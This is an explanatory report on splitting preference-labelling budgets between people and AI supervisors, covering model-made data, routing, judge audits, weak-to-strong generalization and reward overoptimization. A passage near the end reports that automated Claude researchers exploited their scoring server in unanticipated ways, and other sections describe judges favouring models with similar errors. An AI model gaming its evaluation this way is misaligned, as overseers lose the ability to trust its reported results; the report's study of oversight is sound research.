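On helpfulness, most of the improvement from model-made data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then the gains levelled off. Olmo's win rate against reference answers even fell, from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that data quality limited the gains, since a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the data and a single judge labelled it. As Olmo's win rate fell, the share of its responses that ended mid-sentence, an easily measured warning sign, rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

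Human data never produced better results than model-made data at the same cost. Models trained on a few hundred pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, performed about as well as they had before training. With 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, Llama and Qwen surpassed their best results from model-made data, but Olmo did not. The break-even point for Llama and Qwen could be anywhere between $1,000 and $13,000, because the team tested no amounts in between.

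On summarization, human data never matched model-made data for any of the three models. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and at best 72% with model-made data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% with $300 of data, then rose to 42% at $7,800 and 53% at $15,600.

These budgets leave out setup costs. With the $6,900 of staff time and audit labels from the earlier example, a $400 model-made dataset would cost $7,300. That is slightly more than half of the $13,000 for the human data, rather than less than a thirtieth, though the human data would have setup costs too.

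### Labels were not the only difference

Qwen did better at summarization with 10,000 to 20,000 model-made summary pairs, which cost a few hundred dollars, than with 12,000 human-labelled pairs. It also did better with the model-made data when the numbers of pairs were similar, so the price of labels can't fully explain the result.

The two datasets differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. For the model-made data, an 8-billion-parameter model invented the Reddit posts and wrote both summaries. The human-labelled data had real posts and summaries from a project published in 2020, when models wrote less well. Every model was first trained to imitate the chosen responses, so better-written responses would have helped regardless of who labelled them. Olmo and Llama could hardly summarize before this training, so the imitation step probably accounts for much of their improvement.

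The helpfulness test also gave the model-made data an advantage. Banerjee and colleagues took the test prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and they had built their artificial conversations to resemble that dataset in format and length. The human examples from HelpSteer3 averaged 1,052 tokens, compared with 180 in Anthropic's data. The results are useful to a developer choosing between buying a complete human dataset and generating one, but much less useful for deciding whether people or a model should label prompts and responses the developer already has.

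An LLM judge with 20 billion parameters scored all the results. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, the two researchers agreed only 60% of the time, so their labels were a poor standard for checking the judge. A second LLM judge agreed with the first on 84% of helpfulness comparisons but only 66% of summarization comparisons.

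The judge's instructions for summaries also put format ahead of content. A summary was supposed to lose if it repeated itself, showed its planning or ran longer than the post, even if it covered more. Models trained on human data wrote summaries of 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on model-made data. The models trained on model-made data wrote shorter responses on both tasks, so judges' common bias towards long answers doesn't explain their success. The strict format rules may explain some of their success on summaries.

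### Reddit votes and failed mixtures

All three models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which takes its labels from Reddit votes, performed worse than their untrained baselines. The dataset counts a comment as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post. Limiting the data to four question-and-answer forums, to pairs with a large difference in votes, and to one pair per post did not fix the problem.

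Banerjee and colleagues think the cause lies mainly in the votes, which reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. But Lee and colleagues had already tried the same dataset in 2023, with both the votes and a model's labels, and found no meaningful improvement with either after correcting for length. This suggests that the comments, as well as the votes, are poor training data for an assistant.

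Banerjee and colleagues also report that Anthropic's dataset gave results between those of HelpSteer3 and the Reddit data. But they say in their appendix that they used Anthropic's data only for testing and as a template, so it is unclear what that result refers to.

The next experiments mixed human and model-made data on a budget of $13,000. Model-made pairs are so cheap that even a small share of the budget buys a lot of them. Spending 95% on human data gives about 9,500 human-labelled helpfulness pairs and 64,000 model-made ones. Spending 99% gives about 9,900 human-labelled pairs and 12,700 model-made ones.

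No mixture of human and model-made data clearly beat the better source alone, and some did worse than both. Llama's summarization win rate was between 52% and 56% with mixed data, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for model-made data. Summaries from models trained on mixtures averaged 37 tokens, far shorter than with either source alone, so the two kinds of example may have interfered with each other during training.

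Lee and colleagues also found no clear benefit from training one reward model on both human and model labels for summaries. People preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, a difference within the margin of error. Both teams pooled the data without choosing which pairs people should label.

### The evidence for small supervisors

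Only two studies, one by Tao and Li and one by Afzali and colleagues, tested supervisors smaller than the supervised model. Their results support the claim that a supervisor with a tenth to a hundredth of the supervised model's parameters can label everyday dialogue about as usefully as crowdworkers can, after training on at least several thousand human labels. This evidence covers supervised models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neither study gives good evidence that small supervisors are better than people.

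The claim is weaker for summarization, where people agree with one another more often. Afzali and colleagues tested trained supervisors with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which matched human labels on only 61–63% of summary pairs, compared with 73–77% agreement between people. In their replication of Tao and Li's method, OPT models trained on the small model's labels beat their starting models only 50.0% of the time on average, so preference training had no visible effect. They won 55.2% of the time with human labels and 58.2% with confidence weighting. This is hard to reconcile with Tao and Li's finding that the small model's labels beat human labels on the same dataset.

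Size seems to matter less for a trained supervisor than for a prompted one. Increasing a trained supervisor from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its average agreement with people from 62.5% to 65.7% (Afzali et al.). Among prompted PaLM 2 models, agreement was about 15 points higher for Large than for Extra-Small. The comparison is rough because the PaLM 2 figures cover only pairs on which the annotator was confident, and noisy human labels limit how high any agreement rate can go. Still, it supports spending money on seed labels before a larger supervisor.

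Only Lee and colleagues had people rate the final responses, and in their experiments the supervisor was never smaller than the model it supervised. All the evidence for smaller supervisors comes from ratings by reward models and GPT-4, which may share the supervisors' preferences.

A developer can fill this gap with seed labels they have already bought. They can train the small supervisor on half of them, have it label the other half, and then train the large model on that other half twice, once with the human labels and once with the supervisor's. People can then compare responses from the two resulting models without knowing which is which. About 1,070 comparisons are enough to measure the preference to within 3 percentage points. At $1.57 each, the comparisons would cost about $1,700, less than 4% of the $44,200 for seed labels in the earlier example.

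## How to divide a budget between people and models

A developer can split a labeling budget between human labels and model labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measured how the best split changes with the size of the budget. A version of Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters labeled training data for a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about science, reading passages and everyday situations, not preference comparisons, and their known answers served as the good labels. A good label cost $1 and a label from the small model $0.10. The larger model trained on the small model's labels first and then on the good ones.

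| Budget | Best purchase | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $64 | Only cheap labels | 640 cheap labels teach more than 64 good ones |
| About $256 to $512 | A mixture | The model learns most of what cheap labels can teach, and good labels then improve on it |
| About $1,024 and above | Only good labels | There are enough good labels to learn the task without help |

Mallen and Belrose call these regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant, with no sharp boundaries between them. Averaged over three of the tasks, the best purchase at $257 was roughly 1,220 cheap labels and 135 good ones, a ratio of about nine to one, with about half the money spent on each kind. At $1,025, cheap labels still made up 30% of the best purchase but only about 4% of the spending. By $4,097, the best purchase included no cheap labels.

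The dollars in this experiment are notional. Each one stands for the price of one good label, and Mallen and Belrose had in mind tasks where a label costs far more than a real dollar. At the earlier price of $26.14 for a doctor's label, the budget at which it is best to buy only good labels would be about $26,800.

The budgets also leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels per task used to train the small model. At $1 each, these labels would cost nearly eight times the budget at which buying only good labels became the best choice. A developer without a supervisor would do better to train the large model directly on those 8,000 labels. The two regimes that use cheap labels apply to developers who already have a supervisor or can prompt a judge that needs no seed labels.

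Larger supervised models needed fewer good labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, with cheap labels from an older OpenAI model that was right 70% of the time. Either 256 or 1,024 good labels brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama knew, but neither number reliably brought out what the 8-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. Mallen and Belrose treat this as weak evidence, partly because OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4o mini in ways that make exam questions easy. The models had also learned most of the answers before any labelling began. A company's own rules about tone or policy may take more labels, since the model can't have learned those in advance.

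### Sending people the pairs that a model gets wrong

Instead of deciding only how many labels to buy from each source, a developer can choose which pairs people see. In routing, a model labels everything and people relabel the pairs on which it is likely to be wrong. The average price is then

price per pair = model price + share sent to people × human price

At $1.30 for a human label and $0.0102 for a model label, sending 10% of the pairs to people costs $0.14 per pair.

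The simplest way to route is to pick the pairs the model is least certain about. Mallen and Belrose tried this by using the good labels on the questions that the larger model was least certain about after training on cheap labels. At a budget of $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy did not change at the other budgets they tested.

One reason for such a small gain may be that questions which are hard for a model can be hard for people too. What a developer gets from sending a pair to a person is

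gain = person's chance of being right − model's chance of being right

If the model is right 60% of the time on some kind of pair and people are right 90% of the time, using people instead of the model costs $4.33 per extra correct label. If the model is guessing and people are right only 55% of the time, each extra correct label costs $26.

### Learning which pairs need people

Researchers at Ai2, a non-profit research institute, tried to learn from data where human labels help most. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes the method:

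1. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 both labelled more than 10,000 pairs, which became a public dataset called MultiPref.
2. The team made many versions of the dataset, each with human labels on different pairs and GPT-4's labels on the rest. They trained a reward model on each version and scored it on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.
3. They fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs people had labelled. It uses counts, such as how many human-labelled pairs had long prompts or two similar responses.
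4. They used the formula to predict scores for new mixtures without training on them, and chose the mixture with the highest prediction.

A mixture of human and model labels, with about 37% from humans, produced a better reward model than human labels alone, and similar patterns appeared in other preference datasets. At the prices above, such a mixture costs $0.49 per pair instead of $1.30.

Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple pairs don't need a person and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models. This explanation fits the gain formula and is a reason not to rely on the model's uncertainty alone when choosing which pairs to send to people.

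The price of $0.49 excludes the cost of learning the formula, which requires both human and model labels on the same pairs. Human labels on 10,000 pairs cost $13,000, and a developer who bought them only for this purpose would need to label about 16,000 more pairs to recover the money. Using MultiPref avoids this expense if its crowdworkers' strengths resemble those of the developer's own annotators. The team used RewardBench both to choose the mixture and to judge it, so some of the advantage may not carry over to other tests. GPT-4 was probably much larger than the reward models it labelled for.

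### Correcting labels in rounds

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, needed far fewer human labels. They worked with Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summarization data, and trained a policy with 3 billion parameters. Their method uses a reward model to find the supervisor's mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair from written instructions.
2. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trains on those labels.
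3. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. The developer subtracts the loser's score from the winner's and sorts the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of the others. A small or negative gap suggests a mistake or a hard pair.
4. The developer reverses the labels with the most strongly negative gaps without asking anyone, and people label the next pairs in the order.
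5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels with larger gaps. The doubtful labels stay out of the training data.
6. The developer repeats steps 3 to 5, lets in more of GPT-4o's labels as the data gets cleaner, and finally uses the last reward model to label the whole dataset for DPO.

Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. The human labels came to 6% of the full dialogue dataset and 7% of the full summarization dataset. With these labels, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on dialogue, up from GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% on summaries, up from GPT-4o's 78.8%.

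The next table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the policy's response after DPO to its response before DPO. With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on all pairs | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels on a chosen 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
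| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels on 6% of the 161,000 dialogue pairs would cost about $12,600 at $1.30 each, compared with $209,300 for all of them.

The results depended on how the human and model labels were used in training, as well as on which pairs humans labeled. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the reward model rose from 75.0% to 87.7% on dialogue over five rounds. The training data repeated the human labels and left out doubtful model labels. When Xu and colleagues dropped both steps, the reward model reached only 75.8% with the same number of human labels. Without any human labels it ended at 75.7%, so it could not correct GPT-4o mini's mistakes by itself.

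Each round also delays the work, because people can't start labelling until the reward model has finished training. Each round covers 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset, so labelling 6% of the dataset takes six rounds. Labelling in rounds gained up to 4.2 points over labelling everything at once, but smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds.

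### What counted as a human label

Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels. They trained a reward model on the public labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summarization labels. They used the edited labels in place of people's answers during routing and as the standard for measuring accuracy.

A reward model can reproduce such labels much more easily than people's actual choices. Anthropic's original dialogue labels are too noisy for any supervisor to match 90% of the time. Real annotators would also make more mistakes on the close pairs that routing sends them, whereas the edited labels counted as correct on every pair. The editing did improve the labels by one measure, since the policy trained on them won 55.7% of dialogue comparisons, compared with 51.0% for the policy trained on the originals. But 6–7% is best treated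 as an optimistic estimate of how many human labels routing requires.

Neither routing study tested a supervisor smaller than the model it supervised. GPT-4o's size is unpublished, but it is presumably far larger than the 3-billion-parameter policy, and the reward model was larger too.

### Why mixing by money alone did worse

In the failed mixtures of Banerjee and colleagues, the human and model labels were on different pairs, so spending more on human labels did not remove wrong model labels from the training data. In RLTHF, each human label replaced a model label on the same pair.

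Dividing the same pairs between people and a model is not enough either if the people's share is picked at random, as in RLTHF's random mixture. GPT-4o mislabelled about a quarter of the dialogue pairs, so people labelling a random 6% of them could correct only about 1.5% of the dataset. Under RLTHF's method, people labelled about 24% of the pairs in a chosen quarter of the data, nearly as many as GPT-4o had got wrong there. The reward model then extended those corrections to the other three quarters.

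The order and weight of the labels probably matter as well. RLTHF repeated the human labels and left out doubtful model labels. Mallen and Belrose trained on the good labels last, so that cheap labels could not overwrite what the model had learned from the good ones. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data would have improved their results. A developer who cannot afford more human labels can still use the confidence weighting described earlier.

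### Auditing with fewer human labels

Developers also pay people to evaluate models, for example by measuring how often users prefer a new model's responses to an old one's. An LLM judge can do most of this work if people check some of its answers. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how many answers people should check, but its results don't apply to training a model.

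Their estimate is the average, over all items, of

judge's score + (human score − judge's score) × c ÷ p

where c is 1 if a person checks the item and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that a person checks it. Dividing by p makes each checked item stand for the unchecked ones like it.

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of responses and picks the new model's response 600 times. People check a random 110 of the pairs. In 12 of these, the judge picked the new model and the person picked the old one, and in 5 they did the reverse. The judge therefore gave the new model 7 extra wins in 110 pairs, or 6.4 percentage points, so the correction lowers the win rate from 60% to 53.6%. The corrected rate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, but a worse judge makes it noisier.

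A developer who sends more items to people pays more per item, and one who sends fewer gets a noisier correction. The best share is

share sent to people = √[(model price ÷ human price) × error ÷ (variance − error)]

The error is the average squared difference between the judge's scores and people's scores. The variance measures how much people's scores differ from item to item. For yes-or-no answers scored as 1 and 0, the error is the share of items on which the judge and the person disagree. The variance for these answers is 0.25 if people choose each answer half the time.

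For a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time, at $1.30 for a human label and $0.0102 for a model label, the share is

√[(0.0102 ÷ 1.30) × 0.15 ÷ (0.25 − 0.15)] = about 11%

The cost of reaching a given precision, relative to paying people for every item, is

(share + model price ÷ human price) × (variance − error + error ÷ share) ÷ variance

which comes to 0.69 here, a saving of only about 31%. Measuring a win rate to within 3 percentage points takes 1,067 human labels, or $1,387, without a judge. With the judge, it takes about 690 human labels and 6,330 model labels, which cost about $957 together.

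The saving is much smaller than one might expect from the 11% because the developer needs about six times as many items. Each item without a human check provides less information, and the correction still depends on human labels. Even a free judge would save at most 40%, because the relative cost can't fall below the error divided by the variance, which is 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 0.6.

| Judge agrees with people | Share sent to people | Saving | Saving if the judge were free | Saving with graded scores |
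|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | none | none | 17% |
| 80% | 18% | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 85% | 11% | 31% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 7% | 51% | 60% | 55% |
| 95% | 4% | 72% | 80% | 73% |

A judge that agrees with people less than about 75% of the time saves nothing under this estimator, so the developer should pay people for every item. Several judges in the earlier experiments are close to that threshold. PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs, which would save about 6%. Savings are also limited when the judge is no better than the model it judges.

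### Getting more from the same judge

In the last column of the table, the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If a judge is right 85% of the time and always reports 0.85 for its choice, the squared error is 0.15² on the items it gets right and 0.85² on those it gets wrong. The average is 0.1275, compared with 0.15 for yes-or-no answers, which raises the saving from 31% to 40%. A judge with 75% agreement also becomes worth using. These figures hold only if the judge's probabilities match how often it is right. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a tuned estimator that multiplies all the judge's scores by a number chosen from the data, so that an unreliable judge has less influence on the result.

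Graded scores also helped in practice. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three language models classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They used the answers, corrected with a sample of human labels, to estimate differences such as how much more opinion appears in one group of news outlets than in another. Keeping the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices reduced the typical error of these estimates by 3.4% to 20.8%. A 10% reduction has about the same effect as 23% more data. The advantage depended on the human correction, and without it the probabilities did better in only five of nine comparisons. Wang and Li tested regressions, so the gain for a simple win rate could differ. They also did not train a model on the labels.

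A developer can also vary the chance of a human check from item to item. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive an optimal rule in which this chance rises with the square root of the judge's expected squared error, and people check all the most doubtful items. If the judge's probabilities are reliable, an item it rates 50–50 is about five times as likely to go to a person as one it is 99% sure about. The estimate remains unbiased because each correction is divided by the chance that its item would be checked.

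Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this rule on the win rate of GPT-4 against Claude 2.1. It reached a typical error of 5 points for about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive labels in that test came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people, and the judge was a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict them. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, the rule was hardly better than checking items at random, because the judge's uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. Checking a fixed share of items at random still cost less than having people label everything.

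Developers also have to estimate the error and the variance before they can use either formula. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no similar data, they started with expensive labels on 200 items. When yes and no are equally common, 200 human labels already measure the average with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points, so a developer who needs no more precision than that can stop there and skip the judge.

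### A procedure for dividing the budget

The labels people give to routed pairs can't also serve as an audit of the judge. Suppose a developer routes 20% of pairs to people, and the judge agrees with people on 60% of those pairs and 90% of the rest. The judge's overall agreement rate is 84%, but the routed labels alone would put it at 60%. An audit needs pairs drawn at random, or a known chance of selection for every pair. A developer can keep routing and auditing separate in four steps.

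1. **Pilot.** Two people label the same 200 random pairs, and each candidate judge labels them too. This measures agreement to within about 6 points, which is enough to reject poor judges and to make a first estimate of the break-even point.
2. **Audit.** People label 800 new random pairs, which stay out of the training data. The pilot pairs won't do, because the judge that scored best on them probably had some luck. The developer looks at the agreement rate separately for pairs where people preferred the shorter response, and for each important topic.
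3. **Route.** The chosen judge labels every pair, and people relabel the most doubtful ones in two batches. After the first batch, the developer compares how often people overturned the judge on routed pairs and on audit pairs. If the rates are 40% and 15%, each overturned label costs $3.25 with routing and $8.67 without. If the rates are similar, routing isn't finding the mistakes. A second opinion on some of the routed pairs shows whether people agree with one another there, since overturning a label is no improvement if the next person would restore it.
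4. **Re-audit.** After each training round, people label 800 random pairs of responses from the updated model. Two audits of this size can detect a fall in agreement from 85% to 80%. Two audits of 200 pairs usually can't.

The table gives the cost of these steps for 50,000 pairs and two training rounds. The 10% share of pairs routed to human annotators is an assumption, set somewhat above the share in RLTHF because real annotators make mistakes.

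| Step | Human labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 400 | $520 |
| Audit | 800 | $1,040 |
| Judge's labels on all pairs | none | $510 |
| Routing | 5,000 | $6,500 |
| Two re-audits | 1,600 | $2,080 |
| Total | 7,800 | $10,650 |

Human labels on all 50,000 pairs would cost $65,000. Neither that total nor the $10,650 includes staff time or the cost of recruiting annotators. About a third of the $10,650 goes to checking the judge, the part that a developer under pressure is most likely to cut.

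An old audit can mislead even if the judge never changes. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's biases can cancel out on one set of pairs but not on another. For example, a judge might favour long answers by 10 points on casual questions and short answers by 10 points on technical ones. On an even mixture, the audit would find no overall bias towards length. If the developer then selects a set with 80% casual questions, the judge favours long answers by 6 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). Training can cause a similar shift by changing the responses that the judge compares.

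Du and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pairs, using feedback from 17 judges on Chatbot Arena data. The one that allowed for the judge's bias reduced a proxy measure of the policy's shortfall by 29.1% on average. The judges supervised a linear reward formula, which is far simpler than any language model. The experiments did not test how often to repeat an audit, so auditing after every round is a precaution. If agreement falls on one kind of pair, the developer can send all pairs of that kind to people and let the judge keep labeling the rest.

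## What happens when the supervised model is more capable than its supervisor

A supervising model stays the same while the model it supervises improves or is replaced by a larger one. Each judgment then becomes a smaller share of the total cost, but the responses become harder to judge. A small model may be able to tell a working program from a broken one but fail to notice that one of two working programs has a security flaw.

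### Cheaper judgments and costlier mistakes

By the noise formula, a supervisor that is right 70% of the time must provide 6.25 labels to match one perfect label, and one that is right 60% of the time must provide 25. In continuous scoring, each extra label also requires new responses from the supervised model, which cost more to generate as that model grows.

Suppose the supervised model has 800 billion parameters and generating a pair of responses costs one unit. An 8-billion-parameter judge adds 0.014 units per pair, and an 80-billion-parameter judge adds 0.14. If the small judge is right 60% of the time and the larger one 70%, the equivalent of one perfect label costs

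25 × 1.014 = 25.4 units with the small judge

6.25 × 1.14 = 7.1 units with the larger judge

The larger judge costs ten times as much to run but cuts the total by more than two thirds. These accuracies are assumptions, and the calculation treats all mistakes as random.

### Mistakes beyond the supervisor's ability

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

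1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to measure how well it could have done.

They summarised each result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model with correct labels − small model)

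Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels. The large model has then recovered 50% of the gap between 60% and 80%. Any share above zero means the large model is more accurate than its supervisor, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing used to pretrain them varied by a factor of up to ten million.

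| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often more than 50% for the largest supervised models | Share rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes more than 40% when the gap is small | Share falls |
| Reward modelling on ChatGPT data | About 10%, almost never more than 20% | Share stays low |

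Reward modelling is the task closest to the choice between human and model labels, and it had the worst results. One explanation Burns and colleagues discuss is that weak labels work well when the large model already has a clear internal representation of the task, so the labels only need to indicate which task is meant. The model may have represented the preferences of ChatGPT's annotators less clearly than whether a film review was positive.

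More training on weak labels can also make the large model worse. When the gap between the models was large, the reward model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. With unlimited weak labels, the large model should imitate the small one perfectly and recover none of the gap.

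*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its bounds on the large model's error depend on the small model's accuracy on new examples and on how well the small model's stated confidence matches that accuracy. The paper also warns against training the large model too long on the small model's labels.

### Attempts to recover more of the gap

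Burns and colleagues improved results on language tasks by rewarding the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest supervised model, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But Mallen and Belrose found that a version of this method was not particularly effective for training an 8-billion-parameter model.

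Another approach uses a chain of models, each labelling training data for a slightly larger one. The chain helped on chess puzzles but not in reward modelling, where it would have added the cost of training every intermediate model.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much larger improvement from 2026. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the supervised model had 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%. The automated work cost about $18,000, roughly the price of 13,800 human labels at $1.30 each. A developer would pay that only once if the resulting method also worked on other models.

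The winning method apparently did not work on a much larger model. The news site gentic.news reports that it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a production version of Claude Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise says in its headline that the results vanished in production. A null result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it gives a developer no reason to budget for one.

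The automated researchers had access to a server that scored their attempts, so they may have adapted their methods to that test. Anthropic says they also exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. The search also depended on trusted answers, which are needed to calculate the share recovered.

### Training against a small reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far reinforcement learning can optimize a policy against an imperfect reward model before the policy's responses get worse.

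"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators because human labels would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The study trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. It then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller reward model and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

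The small model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

improvement in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The coefficient α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors use up the gains. In these experiments α was almost the same for every size of reward model, while β was lower for larger ones.

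The formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the improvement is β × d. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the best distance is 2.7 and the improvement is 1.36. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the best distance rises to 4.5 and the improvement to 1.79, about a third more. In either case, a policy that moves 2.7 times the best distance loses the whole improvement. Without a penalty on distance, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a developer who trains for about 2.7 times the best number of steps can lose everything the run gained.

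A small reward model needed no fewer labels than a large one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. Above that number, more labels improved the results, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes the lack of an explicit law for the number of labels, the quantity a developer with a labelling budget most needs to know.

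Switching to DPO doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### Larger policies with the same reward model

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a reward model with 12 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the larger policy. The larger policy started with better responses and improved less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the reward model overrated both by almost the same amount. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

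This result is encouraging for small supervisors, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit their errors faster. However, the experiment tested only two sizes of policy, and the gold model was no larger than the larger policy. If both the reward model and the gold model overrated a response, the experiment counted it as an improvement.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on mathematics, programming and science questions fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, or from less than a third of the reward model's size to more than six times its size.

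But a small supervisor can't be the whole explanation, because the gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which was never smaller than the policy. Larger policies may have less room to improve on these tests. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models are the cause. They didn't compare the results with human labels, so the experiment doesn't show that human supervision would have done better.

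The results for the 9-billion-parameter policy let us compare the cost of an equal-sized reward model with that of a larger one. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 50.7 on five tests.

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | Average score | Relative computing per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4 | 52.3 | 72 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 53.0 | 288 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 164 |
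| 32 billion | 16 | 53.6 | 656 |

The last column estimates computing, with one unit per billion parameters for writing or scoring a response, and excludes the computing used to update the policy. The larger reward model with four responses scored slightly better than the smaller one with sixteen and used little more than half the computing. The scores differ by only half a point, so the reduction in computing is more certain than the improvement in score.

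On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, however, the smaller reward model did clearly better than the larger one. Hou and colleagues think the larger model may have fitted noise in the preference labels. Improving preference labels may therefore help more than using a larger reward model.

A small model can also save money by choosing training prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prompts selected with a small model also improved a larger model's training. Adding more newly collected prompts made the results worse.

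### Errors that both models make

A supervisor can't correct mistakes that it would make itself. If it shares a misconception with the supervised model, it will reward the wrong answer, and their agreement will look like evidence that the answer is right.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of this problem, because two accurate models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. A better measure compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

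similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to use the models' probabilities and to distinguish between different wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

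In one study, nine models judged whether other models' answers were correct, without seeing a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones.

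The same team first trained small supervisors, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on correct labels for 15 language tasks. It then trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the supervisors' labels for those tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% |
| Small supervisor | 79.2% |
| Large model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

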